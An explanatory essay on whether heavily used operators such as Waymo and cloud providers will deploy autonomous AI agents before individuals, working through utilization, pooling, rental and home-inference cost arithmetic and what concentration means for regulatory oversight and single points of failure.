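# Whether heavily used operators will deploy autonomous AI agents first, and what that means for oversight

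## What utilization means and who counts as an operator

Americans drove the average household vehicle for about 65 minutes on a typical day in 2022 and left it parked 95 percent of the time, according to the Department of Energy's *Household Vehicles Were Parked 95% on a Typical Day in 2022* (2024). By comparison, a robotaxi (a driverless taxi) in the fleet of Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, carries passengers for roughly five hours a day.

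Those five hours are a rough estimate from three figures of different dates. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, put the fleet at 4,000 vehicles in October 2026. In November, a Waymo spokesperson quoted by the forecasting company FutureSearch reported "over half a million trips each week". During 2025, riders took 14 million trips and spent 3.8 million hours in the cars, according to Waymo's *Delivering more for our riders in a year of incredible growth* (2025), or about 16 minutes a trip. Multiplying the weekly trips by 16 minutes, then dividing by the number of cars and by seven days, gives a little under five hours per car per day. If Waymo counted the time of two people sharing a car twice, the true figure is lower. Even so, a robotaxi is used several times as much as a privately owned car, though it still spends most of the day without a passenger.

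Utilization is the share of an asset's available time or capacity that goes to useful work. It matters for artificial intelligence because autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps without a person approving each one, depend on things that cost money whether or not anyone uses them, such as computer chips, vehicles, setup labour and the wages of the people who supervise the agents. An organisation that keeps these resources busy can spread their cost over many jobs. A few such organisations may therefore have autonomous agents before everyone else, but they may not, since individuals can often rent by the minute the same resources that large companies buy.

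Idle time therefore partly determines who deploys agents first, which matters for oversight. If a few companies run most of the early agents, regulators and auditors may find those agents easier to watch and stop, or the public may come to depend on a handful of systems that can each fail all at once, or both.

### Useful work, fixed cost and marginal cost

The definition of utilization depends mostly on what counts as "useful." *To Own or Not to Own?* (Li and Zardini, 2026) models a market in which people rent out their own self-driving cars, and divides a car's time there into waiting, driving to a pickup and carrying a passenger. Paid utilization counts only the time with the passenger. Committed utilization also counts the drive to the pickup, because a car on its way to one customer cannot serve another.

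Utilization also depends on which hours count as "available." Under the rules in CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting*, robotaxi companies in California tell the state's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) how long each vehicle waits between passenger trips. *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) found that Waymo's average wait had fallen to about 18 minutes by the end of 2025. A 16-minute trip followed by an 18-minute wait suggests that a car is in use somewhat under half the time, but the estimate above was a fifth of the day. The difference is presumably the time a car spends charging or in the depot, which counts as part of the day but not as part of the wait between trips. Counting miles instead of time gives another result. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reported that 47.9 percent of the miles Waymo's cars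 drove in California in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard. Anyone who claims that a fleet is heavily used should state which measure they mean.

For chips, utilization is a share of capacity more than of hours. A chip that serves a language model works on many people's requests at once, so it can run all night and still do only a fraction of what it could. The usual way to fill the unused capacity is pooling, which means serving many users from shared capacity so that one user's demand fills another's idle time. Programs call these pooled models on the provider's computers through an interface called an API, which providers usually price by the token, a short piece of text.

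Pooling changes who pays for idle time. A fixed cost is owed however little the asset is used, and a marginal cost is what each additional hour, mile or token of use adds. For a robotaxi, the purchase price is a fixed cost and the electricity for one more mile is a marginal cost. But the same expense can be fixed for one party and marginal for another. A cloud company that has bought chips bears their cost even when they sit idle, while a customer who pays by the token owes nothing between requests. Fixed cost per useful hour falls as utilization rises, and the argument that operators will deploy agents first starts from this fact.

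### Agents, operators and individual users

Lawyers and economists define AI agents in much the same way. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a study of the European Union's AI Act, defines them as systems that pursue complex goals independently, with only limited human oversight. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) adds the ability to plan over long periods. Both definitions leave open how limited the oversight must be. Whether a person approves each step is a clearer test, though it won't settle every case.

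Copilot, the programming service of the code-hosting company GitHub, has features on both sides of that line. Its inline suggestions propose the next bit of code, which is added only if the programmer accepts it. Subscribers can also hand a whole task to Claude or Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, which GitHub (2026) includes in the subscription price. A robotaxi is also an autonomous agent, since nobody approves its lane changes. It sometimes stops for remote assistance, meaning staff at a distance who answer a driverless vehicle's requests for guidance, but it drives the rest of the way by itself. Hubbard counts about four such stops per hundred Waymo rides in California.

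An operator is an organisation, such as Waymo, that runs agents at scale and bears the cost of idle capacity. An individual user is a person who uses an agent for their own purposes, on capacity they own or rent. A student who has an agent tidy up a programming project is one example.

A company that runs a thousand coding agents and pays for them by the token falls between these two cases. It has the scale of an operator, but someone else bears the loss when chips sit idle. When the agents have nothing to do, the company wastes the salaries of the people it hired to check their work and the effort it put into connecting the agents to its systems. It is therefore an operator with respect to supervision and set-up but only a customer with respect to chips. The argument from utilization applies only to its supervision and set-up costs, and how far it applies depends on how large those costs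 are compared with what the company spends on tokens.

### Four roles behind one agent

The phrase "the company behind the agent" conflates four roles. The capacity owner owns the chips or vehicles the agent runs on. The model provider develops the AI model and supplies it to others or uses it itself. A third party may add tools to the model and sell the agent as a service, with a price and terms of use. Finally, someone gives the agent a task, grants it the access it needs, and can stop it.

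The AI Act has names for most of these roles. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, it distinguishes the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of a system, and the deployer, who uses a system under their own authority. It has no separate category for the owner of the chips or the car. Roles can also change, since a customer who turns a system to a new purpose that the Act classes as high-risk legally becomes its provider.

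Waymo fills all four roles when someone orders a ride in its own app. It develops the driving system, and in a filing with the California regulator it also described its permit to carry passengers, its fleet and its app. The passenger sets the car to work only in the limited sense of naming a destination. Waymo decides which car comes, where it waits, which streets it may use and whether it runs in a storm, so it makes more sense to treat the passenger as a customer, like the passenger in any taxi. Waymo does not always fill every role itself. Tamburin and Muller (2026) reported in *Lyft expands its Waymo robotaxi partnership in Nashville* that Nashville is the first city where people can call a Waymo car in the app of the ride-hailing company Lyft.

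Uber is preparing a robotaxi service that divides the roles among companies from the start. The carmaker Lucid builds the vehicle, and the software company Nuro supplies the system that drives it. Uber has committed to buying at least 20,000 of the cars over six years and plans to own and run the service, probably with the help of an outside fleet company, according to TNW's *Uber and Nuro begin employee testing of a Lucid Gravity robotaxi*. Moon (2026), in *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis*, reported the first tests without a safety driver on November 24. The partners expect to launch in the first quarter of 2027, according to GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026). Once Lucid has sold the cars, it holds none of the four roles, much like a chip maker.

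Tesla, by contrast, aims to let customers add their own cars to its robotaxi network. Li and Zardini point out that a car on the network is committed to trips whose timing the owner does not control, and that it may not return in time when the owner recalls it. While the car is committed to these trips, the customer owns the capacity but does not direct it.

Four separate organisations can fill these roles for a coding agent. Copilot offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and GitHub names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Anthropic as hosts for the Anthropic models. If a bank's programmers give Claude a task through Copilot, the bank may be using Anthropic's model on Amazon's machines under a contract with GitHub. The bank's own role is also divided, because its administrator must permit the agent and the code repository's owner must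 switch it on before any programmer can use it.

| Agent | Capacity owner | Model provider | Seller of the service | Who sets it to work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo car, ordered in Waymo's app | Waymo | Waymo | Waymo | Waymo |
| Uber's planned Lucid robotaxi | Uber | Nuro | Uber | Uber, probably with an outside fleet company |
| Private Tesla on Tesla's planned network | The car's owner | Tesla | Tesla | Tesla, until the owner recalls the car |
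| Claude in Copilot, on Amazon's machines | Amazon | Anthropic | GitHub | The customer |
| Downloaded model on a home computer | The user | Whoever released the model | Nobody | The user |

The split between seller and model provider affects who can see what an agent does. When a Copilot customer uses Claude Fable 5, Anthropic keeps the prompts and outputs to run software that detects harmful use, even though the customer's contract is with GitHub. When the same customer picks Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code, nothing goes back to Moonshot. Kimi is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run it on their own hardware, and GitHub runs it with Microsoft on machines in the United States. GitHub passes both models' traffic through its own content filters, so as the seller it can see the traffic in either case.

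An auditor who examines only one party will therefore miss things. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that model providers tend to have more technical knowledge, while firms further down the chain know what the agent is for and the context it operates in. Some risks appear only when somebody combines a model with particular tools in a particular setting, and the model provider cannot fully foresee them.

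Whether agents are "centralized" therefore also depends on which role is meant. Copilot's agents come from a few model developers and run in a few companies' data centres, but the people who give them tasks are spread across every organisation that subscribes. On Tesla's planned network, the cars would be kept in private driveways, while one company would supply the driving system and dispatch them. A prediction that early agents will belong to a few central operators could be right about who runs the chips but wrong about who gives the instructions. Which role matters more depends on what a regulator wants to control.

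### Chokepoints and single points of failure

A chokepoint is a place in a supply chain through which so much activity passes that rules applied there reach most of it. A single point of failure is a component whose breakdown stops everything that depends on it. One company can be both because so much activity passes through it. Suppose a single firm dispatches every robotaxi in a city. A regulator who wants to keep the cars away from a school at three o'clock only has to instruct that firm, but if the firm's dispatch system breaks down, every robotaxi loses its instructions at once. The harm depends on the safe fallback, which is what an agent does when someone halts it or it loses its connection, such as parking out of traffic or saving its work.

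Something can have one of these properties without the other. A government can attach conditions to the sale of chips by a dominant chip maker, which makes the maker a chokepoint, but the chips already in data centres keep working if its factory closes for a month. A small piece of free software inside thousands of agents might bring them all down with one bad update, and there may be no company behind it for a regulator to instruct. Spreading agents among many owners doesn't remove the danger of a correlated failure, in which many agents fail at once because they share a cause. For example, ten thousand privately owned cars with the same driving software can all misread the same road sign.

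Hadfield and Koh list the effects of AI agents on firm size, market power and the fragility of the wider economy among the questions that economists have yet to answer. Some argue that operators with high utilization will deploy autonomous agents first, because they can spread the fixed costs over more work. Others argue that individuals can deploy just as early, because they can rent pooled capacity and pay only for what they use. There is also disagreement about how concentration affects oversight. Some argue that it helps regulators and auditors, who then have a few known companies to inspect and instruct, while others argue that it creates single points of failure, so that one fault, attack or bad decision reaches every agent a company runs.

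## The case that heavily used operators deploy agents first

The argument is that heavily used operators will deploy a new kind of agent first because they have enough work to cover the cost of equipment and preparation while both are still expensive. Less busy operators will follow as prices fall.

### What an idle hour costs

Suppose someone owns the machine an agent runs on. It has a yearly fixed cost F, a marginal cost v for each useful hour, and utilization u. A year has 8,760 hours, so the machine does 8760u hours of useful work, and each of those hours costs:

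F/(8760u) + v

A hypothetical machine with F = $30,000 and v = $2 does the work of a person who costs $20 an hour. An owner who uses it for one hour a day pays about $84 per useful hour, more than four times the price of the person. An operator who keeps it busy 60 percent of the time pays about $7.70. Cheaper electricity would barely help the owner who uses it for an hour a day, because each hour would cost $82 even if the marginal cost were zero.

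The machine breaks even with a person who costs h an hour when u = F/(8760(h − v)), which here is 19 percent, or a little over four and a half hours a day. This is close to the five hours a day that a Waymo car spends carrying passengers, but the dollar figures are made up, so the match is not evidence about Waymo's costs.

By the same formula, the operator at 60 percent use breaks even when the yearly fixed cost falls to about $94,600, while the hour-a-day owner breaks even only when it falls to about $6,600. If the fixed cost halves every year, the busy operator is just under four years ahead. If it falls by 20 percent a year, the lead is twelve years. The argument is therefore strongest for equipment that gets cheaper slowly.

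Who deploys first also depends on the value of the work. Someone whose time is worth $100 an hour breaks even on the same machine with 50 minutes of use a day, well before an operator who uses it four hours a day for work worth $20 an hour. The prediction that heavily used operators deploy first therefore holds only if they and other users want agents for work of roughly similar value.

### How pooling fills the idle hours

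Few people have enough work to keep a machine busy 60 percent of the time. Operators reach that level by pooling users' work, and the gain is easy to calculate if users need the machine at unrelated times.

If each user is active 5 percent of the time, or 72 minutes a day, a machine dedicated to one user has a utilization of 5 percent. Among n users, the average number active at once is 0.05n, and the standard deviation, the typical distance from that average, is the square root of n × 0.05 × 0.95. An operator with capacity for the average plus three standard deviations will run short in a large pool only about 0.1 percent of the time. For 100 users, the average is 5 and the standard deviation is about 2.2, so the operator needs the equivalent of 11.5 machines and utilization is about 43 percent. For 10,000 users, the average is 500 and the standard deviation is only about 22, so the operator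 needs 565 machines and utilization is about 88 percent. Average demand grows in proportion to the number of users, but the fluctuations grow only with its square root, so spare capacity shrinks as a share of the total.

The table shows the cost formula's results at these utilizations for the same hypothetical machine. The last two columns drop the assumption that users arrive independently.

| Users in the pool | Utilization, demand at any hour | Cost per useful hour | Utilization, all demand in the same eight hours | Cost per useful hour |
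|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | $70 | 5% | $70 |
| 100 | 43% | $9.90 | 19% | $19.60 |
| 1,000 | 71% | $6.80 | 27% | $14.60 |
| 10,000 | 88% | $5.90 | 31% | $13.00 |

Most of the saving comes from the first hundred users, who bring the cost down from $70 to about $10. The next 9,900 take off only another $4. A mid-sized company, or a few hundred neighbours who share a fleet, would therefore get nearly all of the saving that a much larger pool would.

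The case is weaker when users are all active at the same time of day. If everyone works the same eight hours, and each user is active for 15 percent of that time, the machines sit idle for the other sixteen hours. Utilization therefore can't exceed a third, however many users join. With 100 users, the agent costs only slightly less than the $20 worker.

An operator can fill the quiet hours with customers in other time zones or with work that can wait until night. This is easier with chips than with taxis, which have to serve a city's rush hour with the cars already there. Peaks in demand make pooling less valuable overall, but they also give an operator with varied customers an advantage over one whose customers all want the same thing at the same time.

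### Validation, permits and people on call

Before an agent can work alone, someone has to provide the hardware, gather evidence that the agent is safe, connect it to the systems it will use, obtain any permits, insure it, and pay people to help when it gets stuck.

Many of these costs are shared across machines. Buying a second car doubles the bill for cars, but not the bill for testing the software that both cars run. If an operator spends V a year on shared costs and has k machines that are busy a fraction u of the time, those costs add V/(8760uk) to each useful machine-hour. With V at $1 million and machines busy 60 percent of the time, that is $190 an hour for an operator with one machine and 19 cents an hour for an operator with a thousand. This advantage comes more from scale than from utilization, since a tiny operator that runs its one machine around the clock still can't afford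 the testing.

Safety validation fits this pattern best because much of the evidence covers every car with the same software, though a new city may require more tests. An operating permit also costs about the same for fifty cars as for five hundred. Integration fits less well. A bank can spread the cost of connecting an agent to its records over all its own tasks, but the next bank has to pay for its own connection, so the agent's seller gains little from having served the first. Insurance is mostly a marginal cost because premiums rise with the number of vehicles or tasks. A heavily used operator's advantage there is presumably its record, since an insurer can price the next trip more confidently after millions of earlier ones.

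Operators can pool human supervisors just as they pool machines. Suppose an agent needs help 2 percent of the time and a supervisor costs $25 an hour. An owner who hires a supervisor to stand by for a single agent spends more than the $20 worker would have cost. An operator with a thousand agents will have about 20 asking for help at any moment. With the same margin of three standard deviations, it needs 34 supervisors, which adds 85 cents to the hourly cost of each agent, provided the requests don't all arrive at once. Individuals can watch their own agents for free, but they then have to stay available, which defeats some of the purpose of having an agent.

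*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) includes several of these costs in a model of an organisation that gives each task to whichever worker, human or AI, costs less after an allowance for risk. The AI's cost is the fixed cost of developing the agent divided by the number of times the organisation deploys it, plus the cost of running it and a penalty for unreliability, breaches of rules and damage to reputation. In the simplest version, the cheapest worker gets the whole task, so a small change in cost can flip the decision. An organisation just past the break-even point therefore has reason to automate the task, while a slightly smaller one does not.

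The risk penalty does not always favour the big operator, since a household name may lose more from one public accident than an unknown firm would. A more serious problem is that Banerjee and colleagues take the number of deployments as given, so the cost arithmetic shows why a busy operator can afford agents but not how it became busy. Having many customers may lower an operator's costs, but it may have gained those customers because somebody covered its losses while its costs were still high. A company that already has customers, such as a ride-hailing firm, also starts with an advantage that has nothing to do with AI.

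### When many firms share one system

Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, estimated the effect of spreading the cost of developing an AI system over more users. They studied 420 partly visual tasks in American occupations, such as checking X-ray images of luggage. In their model, a firm can leave the visual part of a task to its workers, hand all of it to a computer vision system, or have the system narrow down the possibilities and people finish the job. The system's cost consists of an engineering team, training data, computation for training, and computation for each use, and only the last grows with use.

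Greater accuracy also costs more, and the last few points cost the most. To measure how steeply the cost rises, the team trained an image-recognition model in 80 configurations. They also surveyed 3,778 people about how often workers make mistakes at these tasks. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o break each task into visual judgments, which five researchers then checked.

When every firm has to develop its own system, automation is cost-effective for work that earns only 10.8 percent of the wages and benefits paid for this visual work. More than 99.99 percent of firms would automate nothing, because most firms are small. The share rises to 96.7 percent when one system can serve every firm in a narrowly defined industry, and to 99.6 percent when one can serve the whole economy. Even then, the work accounts for less than 4 percent of all American labour compensation.

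The firm-by-firm result, in which a few very large organisations automate first, matches the operator argument's prediction. The results for shared systems fit less well, because once somebody sells a system to the whole industry, a small firm can have it as soon as a large one. Deployment is then spread across many operators, even though development and sale are concentrated.

Several of the assumptions help push the shared figures so close to 100 percent. Li and colleagues add up costs and savings across an industry as if it were a single buyer, which leaves out the cost of fitting the system to each firm and any margin the seller charges. They hold wages, computing prices and the amount of work fixed, count saved labour as the only benefit, and treat human and AI effort as interchangeable. Their estimates also concern image classification, which is very different from planning and carrying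 out a task with many steps. They expect the same logic to apply to language models, because accuracy gets more expensive there too. But a general-purpose model can already do some tasks well without further training, so for those tasks there is less development cost to share and small firms have less reason to wait.

### Why the busiest operators might pull ahead

The cost formula treats v as constant, but Hadfield and Koh's survey of the economics of AI agents considers the case where v falls as a firm does more work. Such a firm can undercut its rivals on each additional job, and the industry tends toward concentration. They suggest that a feedback loop could make v fall. Agents generate data as they work, and the firm trains on that data and can copy any improvement to all its agents at once. Human firms also learn from experience, but their employees have to pass on what they learn to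 one another. If the loop is strong, the busiest operator improves fastest and its lead grows. This is a conjecture, and Hadfield and Koh don't measure the loop's strength.

Hadfield and Koh also ask what has limited the size of firms. Economists usually point to human limitations, since people shirk, need supervision, and can share only so much information in a day. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and their designers can in principle give them goals that leave no motive to shirk. In a 2023 model by Chen, Elliott and Koh, which the survey summarises, firms can merge to combine their capabilities or split to divide them. If AI makes it cheap to keep very different capabilities in one firm, and different markets come to value similar capabilities, then at some point the model's economy shifts suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate across many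 industries.

The model's relevance depends on whether AI makes large organisations cheaper to run. The survey gives a reason to doubt this, because developers cannot be sure what goals their agents have learned. A firm therefore still has to monitor its agents, and monitoring was one of the costs that limited its size. Hadfield and Koh add that large firms need not have market power, and that market power need not harm consumers. Their discussion is also about how big firms eventually become, not which firms deploy agents first.

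### When each answer takes more computing

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Ord (2025) examines a change in how developers make models more capable. For years they relied mainly on bigger training runs, which are a fixed cost. Reasoning models also improve when they do more computation while answering each request, which is called inference. Ord asks what would happen if trained models stayed at about the level of OpenAI's GPT-5 and most further progress came from extra inference for users' requests.

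Once a developer has trained a model, it can use the same chips to run many copies of it. Ord cites an estimate from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that there could be millions. If a model needs a hundred times as much inference per task to match one that relies on training alone, those chips can handle only 1 percent as many tasks. Running costs also rise, by up to ten times for every tenfold increase in inference. The first systems to match people at a job might therefore cost more than the people do, which would give governments and safety researchers some time to study them before they spread.

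This scarcity supports the operator argument, though Ord does not discuss utilization. If there is capacity for only one task in a hundred, some users will go without, and Ord expects those with more money to get more capable AI. OpenAI already charged ten times as much for the version of its models that used the most inference. The operator argument also assumes that a busy operator will outbid individuals because it earns more from each hour of capacity. That is probably true of routine work but less obviously true of a scientist with one hard problem, and extra inference helps most with difficult tasks whose answers are easy to check. Ord mentions spending a thousand times as much on a hard mathematics problem as on a simple question.

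Ord expects open-weight models to matter somewhat less in this scenario, because downloading a model saves the user the cost of training but not the cost of inference. For the same reason, he expects stolen models to be worth less to a thief who wants to run them at scale. People who need only a few answers, such as someone looking for help with a chemical or biological weapon, are an exception because they can afford a great deal of inference on each one.

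*Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, published by Ord in December 2025, estimated the cost of having AI agents do an hour's worth of human work. Ord used a chart from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, and compared the agents with a software engineer at $120 an hour. At their most economical, models ranged from 40 cents an hour for xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3. On the longest tasks it could complete half the time, o3 cost $350 an hour. Ord found moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising, but warned that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and possibly several times too high. His method may also overstate costs, because it divides a budget large enough for the most expensive successes by the length of a more typical task.

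If marginal costs did approach human wages, heavy use would not help much. With v at $18 instead of $2, the hypothetical machine would have to be busy 171 percent of the year to compete with the $20 worker. Heavily used operators would be priced out too, and the early users would be those with the most valuable tasks.

Ord's report also gives reasons to expect less concentration. Like other software, language models have so far had a large upfront cost and a small cost for each additional customer, which tends to leave an industry with a handful of companies. If spending shifts from training to inference, smaller companies may be able to compete.

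The report's appendix approximates a model's lifetime computation, excluding later rounds of training, as ND + dNI, where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, d the number of questions the model answers and I the number of tokens in each answer. Dividing by d gives N(D/d + I) per answer. Like the ownership formula, this adds a fixed amount spread over all uses to an amount for each use. Ord's typical figures for a model of GPT-4's generation are ten trillion training tokens and a thousand tokens per answer. With these figures, a provider that answers a billion questions needs roughly 11 times as much computation per answer as one that answers a trillion. If every answer takes a hundred times as many tokens, the smaller provider needs only about 10 percent more than the larger one.

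So the hundredfold increase that makes agents scarce also removes most of the large developer's advantage in training, but it doesn't help owners of idle chips. When inference makes up most of the bill, so does chip time, and the operators who keep their chips busiest still pay the least per hour of use. Model development might become less concentrated while ownership of chips stays as concentrated as before.

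Inference can also spread over many sites, whereas a training run benefits from having its chips in one data centre. Ord concludes that governments would find it harder to monitor AI by watching the largest data centres, and that export controls on chips and rules requiring cloud companies to identify their customers would probably work less well. Legal thresholds based on training would also weaken, since a model trained with 10^24 operations might, with ten thousand times the inference, perform like one trained with 10^27. But the sites may still have few owners, because one company can run fifty data centres.

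This argument assumes that training has stopped delivering large gains, and the supposed plateau has already moved once. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), a version of the report from eight months earlier, placed the plateau at the level of GPT-4. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. That supports Ord's view that reasoning matters, but it doesn't show whether the extra computation goes into serving customers or into training better models.

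Ord also considers a training method in which a developer has a model reason at length, trains a new model to give equally good answers without the long reasoning, and repeats the process. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go far better than any human this way, though Ord cautions that the method may not work for language models. If it does, the cost of reasoning becomes part of the fixed cost of development again, and the advantage of scale returns. Developers could also improve their best models for some time without outsiders knowing, because the AI Act's requirements for such models apply only once they are on the European market. The first heavy users of the most capable agents would then be the companies that built them.

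## The case that individuals can deploy just as early

In the hypothetical example, an owner who uses the machine for an hour a day pays about $84 per useful hour. Someone who rents it for an hour pays a price that depends on its total use by all customers, so their own utilization doesn't affect the hourly price. This is the main reply to the operator argument. It applies to the cost of anything a customer can rent, but customers still bear some other costs themselves.

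### Renting an hour instead of buying a machine

At 60 percent utilization, the owner's cost is about $7.70 an hour. If the owner adds 25 percent, an hour sells for about $9.60, and a person who needs one hour a day saves about $10.40 a day compared with hiring the $20-an-hour worker.

Renting also shortens the light user's wait. The busy owner can start when the machine's yearly cost falls to about $94,600, and a renter who pays the 25 percent markup can start when it falls to about $73,600. If the cost halves every year, the renter starts a little over four months after the busy owner, while an owner who uses the machine for an hour a day would start almost four years after. If the cost falls by 20 percent a year, renting cuts the wait from twelve years to a little over one.

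These results depend on how much the seller charges above its own cost. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) compared the cost of running the same models on the same work through a cloud API and on an owned server with eight Nvidia chips. The owned server was 2 to 26 times cheaper, and in one case the bill was 19 cents instead of $4.89. In the hypothetical example, if the seller charged twice its own cost, the light user would still save about $4.60 an hour compared with hiring the person. Above 2.6 times cost, hiring the person would be cheaper. Customers with enough work to keep a server busy have good reason to buy one. Even with a 25 percent markup, owning becomes cheaper than renting once the server is in use about 45 percent of the time, or nearly eleven hours a day.

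The reply also assumes that somebody has hours to spare. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. In a shortage, light users with valuable work can still outbid others for an hour, but not if sellers reserve scarce capacity for customers who commit to large volumes.

Peaks in demand also weaken the reply. If all 10,000 users in a pool want the same eight hours, the owner's cost is about $13 per useful hour and the rental price is about $16.25. Renting then saves the light user only $3.75 per useful hour.

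### The set-up cost that remains

Suppose it costs a customer $5,000, including the value of their time, to connect the agent to their files and accounts, explain what they want and try it out. At a saving of $10.40 an hour, the customer recovers that after about 480 hours of use. This takes about 16 months for the hour-a-day user and about five weeks for a customer who runs the agent 60 percent of the time, or 5,256 hours a year.

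The set-up cost therefore restores the heavy user's advantage, even though both customers rent the machine at the same price. Spread over the first year, the $5,000 adds $13.70 to each of the light user's hours and 95 cents to each of the heavy user's. To break even within a year, the light user would need a rental price of $6.30 or less. If the owner charged the same markup and stayed as busy, the machine's yearly cost would have to fall from $30,000 to about $16,000 to allow that price.

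The $5,000 set-up cost is hypothetical, like the machine, and the result is very sensitive to it. If a seller builds a connection once and a hundred customers share the cost, each pays $50, and the hour-a-day user recovers it in five days. Sharing the cost is easiest when many people use the same software, such as a popular email service. Heavy use matters most for set-ups that suit only one customer, like a bank's connection to its own records.

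### Which costs a customer cannot rent or share

The argument for operators holds only for costs that a customer can neither rent nor share. For software agents, the list is fairly short:

- connecting the agent to records and systems that are peculiar to one customer
- explaining what that customer wants
- checking the results
- the customer's own legal and security review
- whatever losses the seller's contract leaves with the customer

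The chips, the model and most of the testing come with the rental price.

The list for vehicles is longer, because a car has to be near its passengers. These costs stay within one city or region:

- depots, charging and cleaning
- local testing and permits
- the drive to the next pickup
- enough cars for the evening rush

A passenger shares all of these by paying for a ride but does not control the car, whereas a customer who rents a chip by the token controls the agent. To control a driverless car in the same way, a person also needs legal permission to run it, remote assistance, and crash insurance, unless they own a self-driving car whose maker supplies these.

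Renting therefore answers most of the operator argument for software, but for vehicles it mostly turns individuals into an operator's passengers.

### Fewer approvals and more tolerance for mistakes

Individuals may also move faster than firms. A person at home can accept the terms of service and start using an agent the same evening, while a company may first have to compare suppliers, negotiate a contract and get its lawyers to agree. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (Knoop and Holtmann, 2026) describes one obstacle for small and medium-sized businesses, which is that sending sensitive data to an outside model raises concerns about leaks and about compliance with laws such as the EU's GDPR and the US health privacy law, HIPAA.

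This advantage covers only what the person controls. An employee who wants an agent to work on the company's code still needs the company's permission. An individual who starts quickly also still accepts the privacy risk, perhaps on behalf of everyone whose messages are in their inbox.

Supporters of individual deployment can also argue that people will accept agents that firms would reject as too unreliable. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) did not expect consumers to demand perfect agents, any more than they demand perfect human ones, but thought consumers would want to know where an agent is likely to fail. They wrote this in an early draft of *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on consumers' agents for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American economics organisation. In the terms of Banerjee and colleagues' model, an individual may attach a smaller penalty to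 risk than a firm does. For example, an agent that books the wrong hotel for one traveller spoils a weekend, but a travel company that made the same mistake for thousands of customers would face a scandal.

Individuals can also be less able to tolerate mistakes than companies. A company with a thousand agents can absorb a bad payment that would empty a family's savings. People are also free to accept risks only for themselves, and a driverless car endangers pedestrians who never agreed to the risk. Shahidi and colleagues note that it is still contested whether the person who delegates a task or the firm that built or deployed the agent should pay for the harm it does. They describe the European Union's 2024 product liability directive, which extends liability to software and its updates, as the most advanced attempt so far to settle such questions. If sellers have to pay for mistakes, they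 will probably restrict what personal agents can do, and the individual's own tolerance for risk will matter less.

### Running a model at home

Some individuals don't need to rent hardware. Someone who bought a powerful computer for games can run an open-weight model on it, and the only further cost is electricity. Because the computer is already paid for, using it for this in the evening can make sense even if it sits idle all day.

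In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models of any size lagged by four months on average, but most people can't run those at home. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) priced the hardware for three large open-weight models at between $60,000 and $240,000.

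Utilization matters again once someone buys a computer for the purpose. Knoop and Holtmann calculated how long a $2,000 gaming card would take to pay for itself against GPT-5 nano, one of OpenAI's cheapest models, which they judged comparable to the small models the card can run. It would take 292 days at 30 million tokens a day, roughly what a small team might use, and 8,772 days, or 24 years, at one million tokens a day. They used list prices for the hardware, which now look optimistic. Hively (2026), in *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*, reported that graphics card prices had soared as memory chips ran short, and Hale (2026), in *The RAMpocalypse has led global PC shipments to drop 20 percent*, linked the memory shortage to a fall in computer sales over the previous year. The shortage doesn't hurt people who already own a suitable machine.

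A home user also wastes most of a chip's capacity even while it is running. To write one more token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. It can use a single reading to serve many requests, but someone running one agent for one task has only one request to serve. In the simplest case in *Inference economics of language models* (2025), a model has N parameters of p bytes each and the memory delivers B bytes a second, so one reading takes pN/B seconds. With b requests at once, the chip produces b tokens in that time, and each token takes pN/(Bb) seconds of chip time. The time per token keeps falling as b grows, until calculation becomes the bottleneck instead of memory. In Knoop and Holtmann's tests, Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card produced 889 tokens a second with 16 requests at once and 1,683 with 64.

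A few individuals have enough work to fill a machine. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Ditching the cloud for local AI*, described processing millions of tokens a day on two mini PCs to avoid API fees. According to TWiT.tv's *Can Local AI Replace Cloud Models?* (2026), Mike Gannotti runs 24 agents with job titles and performance reviews on hardware at home to write educational material and maintain websites. Gannotti uses his hardware almost as heavily as an operator might, so his case is poor evidence that light users can do the same. Owners can also fill idle hours with other people's work. Knoop and Holtmann ran their own tests on consumer cards rented through Vast.ai, a marketplace where people rent graphics cards from one another. There, thousands of small owners can pool their capacity, and the central company only matches them with customers.

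### How well home models work as agents

Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) found in *Intelligence per Watt* that small local models could handle 88.7 percent of a million questions that each needed a single reply, provided each question went to the local model that handled it best. Carrying out a task with many steps is harder than answering a question. The study also found that data-centre chips delivered at least 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt as local chips running the same models.

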